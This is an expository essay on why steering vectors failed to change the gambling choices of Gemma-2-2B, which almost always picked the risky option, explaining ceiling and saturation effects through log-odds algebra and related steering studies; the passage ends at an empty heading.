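# Ceiling effects in steering experiments on models that almost always choose the risky option

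## The experiment in which the model always took the gamble

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are already at or near the top of a measure, so it cannot detect an increase. If half a class gets full marks in an exam, extra lessons cannot raise those pupils' marks, however much they learn. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the measure. Both occur in experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whenever a researcher tries to push a model towards an answer it already gives almost every time.

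In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (May 2025), Zhu, Yan and Griffiths tried to make two models, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B, more or less willing to gamble by changing the numbers inside them while they ran. Google DeepMind released both models for anyone to download, and their names give their rough size in billions of parameters. The method worked on the larger model. The smaller one chose the gamble with a reported probability of 100%, and steering hardly changed that. How to interpret this failure depends on how the experiment measured a choice and what it did to the model, so this section explains those first.

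### Reading a choice from probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character such as the letter "A". For the next position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 256,000 entries in Gemma 2. The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

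Suppose that a prompt offers option A, an 80% chance of $4,000, against option B, a sure $3,000. The researcher need not let the model write a reply, because the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" already show which way it leans. Some probability goes to other tokens that could open a reply, such as "I" or "Option", so researchers commonly divide by what the two letters have between them:

choice probability of A = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

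For example, if "A" has a probability of 0.60 and "B" has a probability of 0.20, the choice probability of A is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. The risky option is the one whose outcome is uncertain, here the 80% chance of $4,000, and the baseline is the choice probability before any steering. The choice probability gives more detail than a written answer, which would be "A" at both 55% and 99% if the model always wrote the likelier letter. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) uses next-token probabilities from Gemma-2-9B for the same reason. Its probability for a risky investment can range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, and values in between show a weaker preference.

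Normalising over the answer letters also discards all the probability that the model assigns to whitespace, punctuation or the opening words of a sentence, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps the sum of the letters' probabilities before normalisation and calls it the option mass, a measure of how far the model complied with the answer format. The discarded probability can be large. If "A" had a probability of 0.002 and "B" of 0.000001 (invented numbers again), the choice probability of A would be 99.95%, although the model would almost never begin its reply with either letter. Zhu and colleagues use the normalised figures and give no option mass. Their sample prompt for the test gambles tells the model to select option A or option B, but does not tell it to answer with the letter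 alone.

Older evidence suggests that the first token can mislead. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the letter with the highest first-token probability against the same model's full written answer. On opinion survey questions, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion version. Refusals accounted for a good part of the disagreement, and a lottery question should be less likely to prompt a refusal than a question about politics. Wang and colleagues did not test Gemma either. Still, a choice probability is best read as the model's leaning at one token, which may not match the answer it would have written.

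### What a steering vector does

While a model processes a prompt, it carries forward a list of numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position. Each layer reads this list and adds to it, and the final version determines the logits. Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives its length as 3,584 numbers in the 9B model and 2,304 in the 2B model.

A steering vector is a list of the same length that an experimenter adds to the residual stream at a chosen layer. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes it as a learned bias added to the activations when the model is in use. The prompt stays the same and so do the model's trained weights. In symbols,

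h′ = h + c × v

where h is the original activation, v the steering vector, c the multiplier that scales it, and h′ the activation with which the model continues its computation. In the work on gambling, a positive multiplier should make the model more risk-seeking and a negative one more risk-averse.

The addition is linear, so doubling the multiplier doubles the push. The choice probability may not change in proportion, because any remaining layers and the softmax formula lie between the push and the probability. The push may also have no effect at all. Braun examined steering on 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and found that its effects vary from one question to the next and are unreliable for many of the behaviours. Since a vector can easily fail to move a model that has no ceiling, such a failure isn't enough to show that a ceiling caused it.

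### Three ways of building the vector

Zhu and colleagues wanted a principled way to find the vector. They proposed inferring from a model's behaviour how much value it assigns to different gambles, then looking for the pattern of activations that goes with those valuations. They called this self-alignment because both the behaviour and the activations come from the model itself.

To measure the valuations, they used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods for mapping a distribution by a long random walk. The model saw two gambles, each with some chance of winning $0, $50 or $100, and had to pick one. The gamble it picked stayed for the next choice, and a new one with randomly drawn chances replaced the other. The two gambles appeared in random order, and the prompt contained no record of earlier choices. The model made 3,000 choices in this way.

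The walk yields a map of preferences on one assumption about how the model chooses. Let π(z) stand for the attraction of gamble z. If the model switches from the current gamble z to a new gamble z′ with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

then over a long run it holds each gamble in proportion to that gamble's attraction. A gamble twice as attractive as its rival wins two times in three, and the model ends up holding it twice as often. The rule is known as the Barker acceptance function and has the same form as standard models of human choice.

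Zhu and colleagues next related these valuations to the model's internal activations. They showed the model single gambles, asked it to say in one word how appealing each was, and recorded the residual stream. They then fitted a Lasso regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, to predict the attraction of each gamble from the activations. The regression's coefficients are the MCMC vector.

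The certainty-equivalent vector came from the same gambles, activations and regression, but with a different behavioural measure. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that someone would accept in place of a gamble, and a person whose certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average payoff counts as risk-averse. The model was asked for the most it would pay to take part if it started with $100. This measured its preferences more coarsely than the 3,000 choices did. Even so, the two vectors were fairly similar in the late layers of the 9B model, with a correlation of 0.64 at layer 41, compared with −0.63 at layer 1.

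Both measures score the model's preference for a gamble, which surely depends on the average payoff as well as the spread of outcomes. The resulting vectors may therefore not represent only appetite for risk.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues built a third vector, the word-list vector, using an established technique called Contrastive Activation, which involves no gambles. They ran a list of words about risk ("danger", "volatility", "gamble", "daring") and a list of words about safety ("certainty", "protection", "shelter", "prudence") through the model, then averaged the differences in activation between the two lists.

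Zhu and colleagues scaled every vector to length one, so the multiplier alone set the size of the push. Multipliers ran from −900 to +900. How strong a push of 900 is depends on the size of the activations at that layer, which they do not report. The same multiplier could be a strong push in one model and a weak one in another.

### Four gambles and one score

The test consisted of four choices between a gamble and a sure amount. The choices were based on the fourfold pattern, a well-documented finding that goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, and these tendencies reverse for losses.

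| Risky option | Sure option | Expected value of the gamble | Expected value of the sure option | Usual human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | $3,200 | $3,000 | Sure option |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | $5 | $5 | Gamble |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −$3,200 | −$3,000 | Gamble |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | −$5 | −$5 | Sure option |

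The expected value is the average result over many plays, so an 80% chance of $4,000 has an expected value of $3,200. The gamble's expected value is slightly better than the sure amount in the first row, slightly worse in the third, and equal to it in the other two. An agent that cared only about the average would take the gamble in the first row and the sure loss in the third, and have no preference in the other two.

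To put a number on the effect of steering, Zhu and colleagues ran each gamble with the vector at a positive multiplier and again at the same multiplier with a negative sign. Steerability, on their definition, is the average difference:

steerability = ¼ × [the sum over the four gambles of (p₊ − p₋)]

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of choosing the risky option under positive and negative steering. As an invented example, let p₊ be 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 on the four gambles, and p₋ be 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. The differences are 0.50, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.20, and their mean, the steerability, is 0.40. The score would be 1 if positive steering made the model certain to gamble and negative steering made it certain not to. It would be 0 if p₊ and p₋ were equal on average, and negative if the model gambled more under negative steering than under positive steering on average. The baseline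 does not appear in the formula, although it limits how far p₊ can rise and how far p₋ can fall.

Zhu and colleagues also used the steerability score to choose which layer to steer. Each layer has its own residual stream and so its own version of each vector. They tried every layer at −900 and +900 and kept the one with the highest score. Because they chose the layer using the same four gambles on which they then displayed the effect, the displayed effects probably overstate slightly how well the method works.

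### What happened in the larger model

In Gemma-2-9B, the best layer for steering choices was 39 for both the MCMC and certainty-equivalent vectors and 41 for the word-list vector. The model has 42 layers, so all three vectors had their largest effect near the very end.

With both the MCMC vector and the certainty-equivalent vector, positive multipliers raised the probability of the risky option above its baseline and negative multipliers lowered it. The word-list vector had little effect. Zhu and colleagues graph these changes but do not list the probabilities. Still, the probability moved in both directions, so the 9B model's baselines cannot all have been at one end of the scale.

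Chen and colleagues provide some independent support, as they steered the same model using a different method. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the residual stream down into separate features with readable meanings, and strengthened a feature that responds to avoidance and caution. The prompt offered a choice between a fund tracking the S&P 500 share index and US Treasury bonds, and the probability of choosing the bonds rose smoothly as they strengthened the feature. They tested only one prompt and its variants, and steered only towards caution, but their finding makes it less likely that the 9B result is an artefact of one way of building vectors.

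### What happened in the smaller model

Zhu and colleagues describe their replication with Gemma-2-2B in an appendix. They must have built new vectors for it, because the original vectors have 3,584 numbers and this model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They tested the model on the same four gambles. They report in two sentences that it chose the risky option with a probability of 100% on all four, which they call a ceiling effect, and that all three vectors therefore showed negligible steerability.

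A model that always gambles isn't maximising its average outcome, because it takes an average loss of $3,200 over a sure loss of $3,000. Its choices also match the usual human choice in only two of the table's four rows. It is unclear whether the model was responding to the risk or to something else about the prompt, such as the letter on the gamble, which is option A in the sample prompt that Zhu and colleagues print.

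The figure of 100% must be rounded. Gemma 2 limits its final logits to the range from −30 to +30, so the scores of "A" and "B" can differ by at most 60. Even at that extreme, the softmax formula gives the less likely letter a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, though the computer's arithmetic may well drop so small a number. If the rounding is to whole percentages, "100%" covers everything from 99.5% upwards. Where the model stood in that range matters, because the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), rise from about 5.3 at 99.5% to about 60 at the extreme.

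### The ratings that did move

In the same appendix, Zhu and colleagues also report asking the models to rate how risky 150 real-world activities are, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The list, which the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia compiled for earlier research, includes passing off someone else's work as one's own, betting on horses, heavy drinking, bungee jumping and trusting a stranger with personal information. The researchers read the answers the same way as for the gambles, with the tokens "1" to "7" in place of "A" and "B".

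Steering changed these ratings in Gemma-2-2B. The statistical tests are analyses of variance, which compare the differences between conditions with the variation that the conditions leave unexplained. For positive steering, the F statistic is 5,092 for the multiplier and 1,711 for the type of vector. For negative steering, the F statistics are 2,839 and 5,787, respectively. In both directions, the MCMC vector had the largest effect and the certainty-equivalent vector the smallest. The word-list vector, which had little effect on the larger model's choices, was in between.

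Such large values of F are not effect sizes, because F increases with the consistency of a shift as well as its size. As an invented example, suppose steering raised the ratings by an average of only 0.1 points, and the shift had a standard deviation of 0.02 across events. With 150 events, comparing steered and unsteered ratings would give an F of about 3,750, even though the change would be too small to matter. Consistent shifts are easy to get here because ratings taken directly from token probabilities have none of the random noise in human answers.

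Converting F to a standardised measure gives a partial eta squared of about 0.97 for the multiplier under positive steering. This is the share of the variation that the multiplier accounts for once the other factors are set aside. Like F, it is relative to how much the events differ among themselves, and it does not measure how many points the ratings moved. Zhu and colleagues show the shifts only as plotted distributions and state no average in rating points. The tests also compare the three vectors with one another, not with an unsteered model, so they provide less evidence about the weakest vector than about the other two. The finding that steering changed the ratings is well supported, but the size of the change remains uncertain.

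The vectors changed the 2B model's ratings, but they might not have changed its choices even with gambles that left room for a change. One reason for doubt is that the ratings responded best at layer 3 for the word-list vector and layer 15 for the other two, in a model with 26 layers, whereas choices in the 9B model responded best at the very end. A vector built for layer 15 is a different list of numbers from one built for the last layer, even if both are built the same way, so one may work when the other doesn't. Zhu and colleagues remark that the best layers for ratings lie at a similar relative depth in the two models. This roughly fits the certainty-equivalent vector, which did best about two thirds of the way through the 9B model and somewhat over half of the way through the 2B model. It does not fit the MCMC vector, which did best about a fifth of the way through the 9B model.

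The other obstacle is that a model's statements about risk can differ from its choices. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four other models and measured both their questionnaire answers and their behaviour in two gambling tasks. Vectors built from descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons and the behaviour in none of 40. The parallel is loose, because these questionnaires asked the model about itself and not about the riskiness of bungee jumping, but the result is enough to show that a vector that changes ratings won't necessarily change choices.

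Zhu and colleagues attribute the null result on the gambles to the ceiling. For positive steering this is hard to dispute, since a probability of 100% cannot rise. But negative steering could have lowered it. If the vectors had turned the model towards the sure option, steerability would have been close to 1, even with the same baseline. Either the vectors did not change the model's leaning towards the gamble, or they weakened it too little to show in a probability so close to 100%. The two sentences in the appendix are compatible with both explanations.

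## Why a probability near one barely moves

The term "ceiling effect" covers two obstacles. The first is the limit of the scale at 100%, which blocks only upward movement. The second is saturation. The probability curve is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, so even a large change in the model's log-odds hardly changes the probability in either direction. Suppose steering halves a model's log-odds for the gamble, from 10 to 5. The probability falls from 99.995% to 99.33%, which is less than one percentage point.

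For Gemma-2-2B, the upper limit of one explains only why positive steering failed. If negative steering did push the model towards the sure option, saturation hid the push.

### How a change in log-odds becomes a change in probability

Let z_A and z_B be the logits of the letters "A" and "B", and let A be the gamble. Both letters share the same total in the softmax formula, so it cancels in the choice probability:

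p = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L = z_A − z_B

Rearranging gives L = ln(p/(1−p)), so L is the log-odds of the gamble. It equals the difference between two scores that the model computes before the softmax converts them to probabilities between 0 and 1.

Now suppose that steering adds a constant to L. If the constant is small, the probability changes by that constant times the slope of the curve, which is

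dp/dL = p(1 − p)

The slope of probability against log-odds is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.0099 at 99% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. A shift of 0.1 in the log-odds therefore moves the probability by 2.5 percentage points at 50%, 0.1 points at 99% and 0.001 points at 99.99%. The slope at 1% is the same as at 99%, so steering effects are just as hard to see in a model that almost never chooses the risky option.

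A larger shift crosses parts of the curve with different slopes, so calculating its effect requires the full formula. The table shows the effect of a shift of 3 in either direction from three baselines. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Baseline log-odds | Baseline probability | After a shift of +3 | After a shift of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.9997 | 0.881 |
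| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.999998 | 0.9991 |

The shift in log-odds is the same size in every row. A shift of 3 in either direction multiplies or divides the odds by e³, or about 20. From a baseline of 0, this moves the model from indifference to a strong preference. From a baseline of 10, a shift of −3 cuts the odds of gambling from about 22,000 to 1 to about 1,100 to 1, so the model still gambles more than 99.9% of the time.

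The middle row shows how the limit differs from saturation. At a baseline of 5, the upward shift raises the probability by only 0.6 percentage points because it is already so close to 1, but the downward shift lowers it by 11 points, which any experiment should detect. At a baseline of 10, the downward shift lowers it by less than 0.1 points. That is still about 20 times as large as the upward change, but both are too small to see on a graph that runs from 0 to 1.

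If a reported probability of 100% is rounded to a whole percentage, it shows only that the log-odds are at least about 5.3. A shift of −3 would lower the probability to about 91% if the log-odds started at that minimum, but the probability would still round to 100% if they started at 10. An extra decimal place helps only a little, since "100.0%" raises the minimum to about 7.6.

### Why steering might add a constant

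All of this assumes that a given push moves the log-odds by the same amount from any baseline. Simple algebra gives a reason to expect that, at least at the end of the network. To compute a token's logit, the model multiplies the final residual stream, entry by entry, by a list of weights belonging to that token, and adds up the products. If u_A and u_B are the weights for the two letters and h is the residual stream, then

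L = (u_A − u_B) · h

Adding a steering vector v with multiplier c replaces h with h + c × v, and the log-odds become

L′ = L + c × (u_A − u_B) · v

The added term does not contain h, so it is the same for every prompt. It grows in proportion to the multiplier and pushes the model towards a particular letter, so a vector added at this point favours the gamble only when the gamble is labelled with that letter.

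Real models depart from this algebra in several ways. They rescale the residual stream just before computing the logits, and later layers can change the effect of a vector added earlier. Gemma 2 also compresses large logits to keep them below 30, so the same push moves a logit of 20 only 56% as far as one near zero. The algebra may best describe the choices of Gemma-2-9B, which Zhu and colleagues steered most effectively near the end of the network, where little remained to alter the push.

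Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved a more general result for a simplified language model without attention layers. The model gives each prompt its own freely adjustable list of numbers and turns that list into logits with a single matrix. Its vocabulary splits into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept, and it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the average activation on prompts for the target concept minus the average on other prompts.

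Let F be the total probability of the target concept's tokens. The proof shows that as the multiplier c increases, F changes at the rate

dF/dc = F(1 − F) × g

The factor F(1 − F) is the slope from the previous section, with F in place of p. The factor g measures how much more, on average, the steering vector favours the concept's tokens than all the others. Dividing by F(1 − F) and integrating shows that the log-odds equal their baseline plus a shift, so the concept's probability follows a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve. The shift can vary from prompt to prompt because g depends on how the probability is spread among the tokens. The shift also need not be proportional to the multiplier, though it can grow at most linearly with it.

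In this model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on the token and the multiplier but not on the prompt, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In a choice between "A" and "B", the ratio of their probabilities therefore changes by the same factor on every prompt, which is the constant shift in log-odds used in the table.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are unrealistic, since a real prompt can contain several concepts and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words. They therefore tested their predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a version of Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, lying and evil. At each multiplier they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the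 concept was present.

The resulting curves were mostly sigmoidal, but some dipped before rising again. In one case, the judge had scored words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil, and a stricter instruction to the judge removed much of the false early rise. Steering at early layers also produced less regular curves. These experiments support the general shape better than a constant shift, because any measure that starts near 0, ends near 1 and changes fastest in between will look like a sigmoid, whether or not the log-odds rise in a straight line.

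### Steering a model that has already seen many examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this more closely in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by varying the baseline and the steering together. They combined steering vectors with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They asked models whether they would say various statements and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The examples showed answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. The models rarely gave such answers without examples, but almost always did after enough of them.

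Their account treats the steering vector and the examples as two contributions to the same log-odds:

L = b + a × c + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's leaning with no examples and no steering, c is the multiplier, and a is how much each unit of the multiplier shifts the log-odds. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much evidence they supply, and α makes each additional example count for less. The steering term a × c doesn't depend on b or N, so in this formula steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whether the model starts out opposed to the persona, undecided or almost certain to adopt it.

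For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the probabilities over 100 random sequences of examples at each of 25 sequence lengths, from 0 to 128 examples. They then fitted the four constants to the averages from 29 multipliers. To check the fit, they left out three neighbouring multipliers at a time and predicted the missing results. The correlation between prediction and result, averaged over five personas, was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, the larger of the two models in the gambling experiment. It was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, a much bigger model.

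The formula also predicted how many examples a model needs before the persona's answer becomes more likely than the alternative. These predictions correlated with the observed numbers at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and at 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. This is a demanding test of the idea that the effects of steering and examples add together, because the number of examples needed depends on both.

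With many examples in the prompt, behaviour was near the ceiling at every multiplier in the range where steering otherwise worked. The formula explains why. Suppose, for illustration, that b is −4 and that steering can shift the log-odds by 3 in either direction. With no examples, steering moves the probability between 0.1% and 27%. If the examples add 4 to the log-odds, the baseline is 0 and steering moves the probability between 5% and 95%. If they add 12, the baseline is 8 and the probability stays between 99.3% and 99.998%. Steering would seem to have almost no effect in this last case, even though the vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount in all three.

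Bigelow and colleagues' experiments are the best available parallel to the gambling result for Gemma-2-2B. Their vector worked with short prompts, but long prompts hid its effect. The gambling experiment tested Gemma-2-2B only under the equivalent of the long prompts.

Steering sometimes worked despite a high baseline. Bigelow and colleagues also tested traits that models display more readily, such as an interest in science and a desire to create allies. Steering still changed the answers, and the response kept roughly the same shape, although the formula's predictions were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.87. This fits the calculation above, because a model that gives an answer 90% of the time has log-odds of only 2.2, so a shift of −3 would lower the probability to 31%. The ceiling becomes a problem at higher baselines, where the log-odds are large compared with the shift that steering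 can produce.

### How strong the evidence is near the ceiling

The high correlations are weakest as evidence for the formula at probabilities near one, which matter most here. Bigelow and colleagues fitted and checked their formula on probabilities, and the curve is so flat near one that it hides errors in the formula as well as steering effects. If the true log-odds were 8 and the formula gave 12, the predicted probability would be wrong by only 0.03 percentage points, and the correlation would barely change. The data strongly support a constant shift over the middle of the scale, but extending it to log-odds of 10 or more is largely extrapolation.

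Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits average behaviour better than the raw results, but an average can hide saturation. Suppose, in another invented example, that half of a set of prompts have log-odds of 6 and the other half have log-odds of −6. The average probability is 50%, which seems to leave plenty of room for an effect. A shift of 3 on every prompt would raise the average only to about 52%, because the prompts start on flat parts of the curve. The same shift would raise a single prompt at 50% to 95%.

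Measuring the log-odds directly avoids the first of these problems. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B in *Why Steering Works*. They took pairs of matched answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite, and tracked the difference between their log-probabilities as the multiplier changed. The log-odds changed roughly linearly for small multipliers, then the curve bent and flattened out at large ones.

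This supports a constant effect per unit of the multiplier, but only for gentle steering. Xu and colleagues also fitted a formula to the entire curve, and it explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. Their formula includes a term that weakens steering as the multiplier grows, with separate constants for positive and negative steering, so the close fit is not evidence for a straight line. The close fit is also not very surprising with so many adjustable constants.

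The flattening that Xu and colleagues observed at large multipliers differs from saturation because it appears in the log-odds themselves. Saturation depends on the baseline and disappears when a researcher switches from probabilities to log-odds. An experiment with a high baseline and a large multiplier could show both effects.

### What happens when the push is too strong

A natural response to a ceiling is to use a larger steering multiplier. If the model's baseline log-odds of choosing the risky option are 10, making it indifferent takes a shift of −10, so a vector that lowers the log-odds by 3 would need a multiplier more than three times as large. Real models soon deviate from the constant-shift account as the multiplier grows, so this may not work as the account predicts.

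Bigelow and colleagues tried multipliers from −10 to 10. With Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted pattern held between about −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond a threshold that differed between personas, the probability drifted towards 50%, even with very many examples in the prompt. The model had stopped responding sensibly to the question, but a researcher who looked only at a fall from 99% to 50% could wrongly conclude that strong steering had overcome its preference.

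Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in a standard transformer, the type of network behind these models, the logits approach values that do not depend on the prompt as the multiplier grows. Each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, and so does the final step that produces the logits. When the multiplier is enormous, the steering vector is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, so rescaling the total to an ordinary size leaves almost nothing but the vector's direction.

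At that point, the ceiling no longer keeps the probability near one, because neither the prompt nor the model's baseline preference affects the choice. The choice probability depends only on which letter the vector favours. In models such as Gemma 2, whose rescaling treats a vector and its negative symmetrically, opposite multipliers would give opposite log-odds. If an extreme positive multiplier gave "A" a probability of 70%, the matching negative one would give it 30%, whatever the two options were. This could look like successful steering of risk preferences even though the gamble had no effect on the choice.

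The choice probability cannot show this because it leaves out the probability of every other token. Xu and colleagues separately tracked the combined probability of their two matched answers, a measure similar to the option mass described earlier. It was highest near a multiplier of zero and declined as steering became stronger. Zhu and colleagues used multipliers of up to 900 on vectors of length one, while Bigelow and colleagues did not scale their vectors to length one, so thresholds from one experiment cannot be applied to the other.

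### When the shift differs between prompts

The constant-shift account also requires that the vector moves the log-odds, which it does not do in some models. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering on phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. They suggest that the model may represent the relevant concepts non-linearly or not at all, or that their method of building vectors may have failed. Even in the models that responded, steering typically worked at only one layer or a few.

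A vector that works on average can also fail on particular prompts. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of the prompts in its evaluation. Saturation cannot explain these failures, because the paper measured the difference between the logits of two answer tokens, which is their log-odds. A multiplier of 8 almost always produced a shift, but the completions often became incoherent or went off topic. For those prompts, the shift in log-odds was close to zero until the steering was strong enough to damage the output.

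Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested the related prediction that if a change of context alters only the baseline log-odds, the curve of behaviour against the multiplier should shift sideways without changing shape. A model with a higher baseline would then reach any given level of the behaviour at a lower multiplier. Pinto compared the curves produced by the same vectors in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model uses tools to work through a task.

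In all five cases in the main comparison, shifting the curve sideways fitted the results better than stretching it vertically. For example, Qwen2.5-7B reached the midpoint of one response curve at a multiplier of about 33 in chat and about 21 as an agent. But in three of the five cases, the size of the shift varied with height on the curve, so the curve's shape had changed too. The results suggest that a constant shift is a good first approximation but not an exact law. However, there were only five cases, and the experiments measured whether the model's written output showed the behaviour, not the probability of a single token.

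In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector meant to favour correct answers by averaging the difference in activations between correct and wrong answers. They added it to Gemma-3-4B while the model answered questions from two tests, one on social bias and one on safety. Before steering, the model gave the correct answer more probability on some questions and preferred a wrong answer on others.

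On the first group, the vector helped the correct answer more. On the second, the same vector helped the wrong answer more. The vector seemed to strengthen whichever answer was already ahead. Yu and colleagues write the effect on two answers, X and Y, as

new log-odds of X over Y = old log-odds + (G_X − G_Y)

where G is the logarithm of the factor by which steering multiplies an answer's probability. A constant shift would make the difference in brackets the same for every question. Yu and colleagues propose instead that, for vectors of this kind, it has the same sign as the old log-odds, so that positive steering pushes a model further from indifference in whichever direction it already leans. Because they measured changes in the logarithm of each answer's probability, the reversal is not a by-product of saturation.

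The way they built the vector probably contributed to this. They used only questions where the correct answer was also the more probable one, so the average difference between correct and wrong answers was also a difference between likely and unlikely ones. When Yu and colleagues built vectors from questions where the model preferred the wrong answer, the vectors pointed in nearly the opposite direction in a two-dimensional projection. The steering test covered one model, two datasets and a narrow range of positive multipliers.

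Bigelow and colleagues' results also count against a general rule that steering favours the leading answer. Their personas started with low probabilities, but positive steering still made the matching answers more likely. So whether a vector steadily pushes the model towards its target or only amplifies an existing preference seems to depend on how researchers build it.

Gambling experiments on a model at the ceiling cannot show whether a steering vector represents appetite for risk or amplifies existing preferences. At a positive multiplier, a vector that represents appetite for risk would raise the log-odds of the gamble whether the model initially preferred the gamble or the sure amount. A vector that amplifies existing preferences would raise them only where the model already preferred the gamble, and lower them where it preferred the sure amount. On four gambles that the model already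 chooses with 100% probability, both vectors would raise the log-odds, and neither would visibly change the probability.

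## What the failure to steer the model towards safety shows

Zhu and colleagues attribute the null result in Gemma-2-2B to the ceiling. Written out in full, that argument has five steps:

1. Before steering, the model chose the gamble with a probability of about 1 on all four test gambles.
2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so positive steering could not raise it.
3. Steerability is the probability of gambling under positive steering minus the probability under negative steering, averaged over the four gambles.
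4. Negative steering lowered the log-odds of the gamble by too little to bring the probability visibly below 1.
5. Steerability was therefore close to zero.

Everything in this argument comes from Zhu and colleagues except the claim about negative steering, which the conclusion depends on. If the probability of choosing the risky option stays at 1 under positive steering, steerability equals 1 minus the average probability under negative steering. Negative steering can lower that probability by up to 100 percentage points in a model that starts at 100%, but by at most 50 in a model that starts at 50%.

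The ceiling explains the null result only if the baseline log-odds of choosing the risky option were large compared with the downward shift the vectors produced. That could be because the baseline was extreme or because the shift was small.

### How small the shift must have been

Zhu and colleagues call the steerability negligible without giving a figure. Suppose they mean less than 0.01. Since the probability of choosing the risky option stays at 1 under positive steering, its average under negative steering must then be above 99%, or log-odds of about 4.6. The table gives the largest downward shift that would keep a single gamble above that level.

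| Baseline log-odds | Baseline probability | Largest shift that leaves at least 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 99.5% | −0.7 |
| 7.6 | 99.95% | −3.0 |
| 10 | 99.995% | −5.4 |
| 15 | 99.99997% | −10.4 |

If the model started at 99.5%, the lowest baseline that rounds to 100%, a shift of −3 would have lowered the probability by about 9 points. That would give a steerability of about 0.09, which is small but visible on a graph. So either the model started well above 99.5%, or the vectors shifted the log-odds by less than one unit.

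*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gives an idea of how large such log-odds usually are. Models chose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. In seven models with downloadable weights, Buchanan and Foster read the log-odds directly and removed the effect of option order. The average strength of preference was 6.1 when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, 4.2 when the higher return came with a higher risk, and 1.8 when the two portfolios were equally attractive by the model's own standards.

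By that measure, log-odds of 10 or more on all four test gambles would be surprising, because two of them have the same expected value as the sure amount and the other two come close. But models differ greatly in how strongly they respond to expected return. One extra percentage point added about 0.04 to the log-odds in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.25 in Gemma-2-9B and 1.5 in Gemma-4-31B. Gemma-2-2B could have an extreme baseline, but that would need an explanation.

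### Whether a taste for risk explains the baseline

A consistent taste for risk could produce all four choices, including the gamble on losses that is worse on average. Suppose that the pain of losing x dollars grows as x^a, where an exponent a below 1 means that each further dollar hurts less than the one before. An 80% chance of losing $4,000 is then preferable to a sure loss of $3,000 if

0.8 × 4,000^a < 3,000^a

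which holds when a is below about 0.78. Any exponent below 1 also makes a 5% chance of losing $100 preferable to a sure loss of $5. For gains, the agent need only value each further dollar more than the last. Zhu and colleagues use an exponent of 0.88 to illustrate human preferences, so the model's curve for losses would have to bend more than that, though not absurdly so.

The strength of the choices is harder to explain this way. An agent that weighs outcomes should care much more about a choice involving $3,000 than about one involving $5, yet the model's log-odds were above 5 for both. A strong taste for risk would also make Gemma-2-2B unusual. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster examined were risk-averse, and Gemma-2-9B was among the more cautious. But they did not test the 2B model, and none of their portfolios involved choosing between losses.

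Simpler rules that ignore risk would produce the same answers. In all four pairs, the gamble contains the larger dollar figure, so a model that picked whichever option mentioned the larger number would always gamble. If the gamble was always listed first and labelled "A", a model that always picked the first option, or the one labelled "A", would do the same.

### The letter on the gamble

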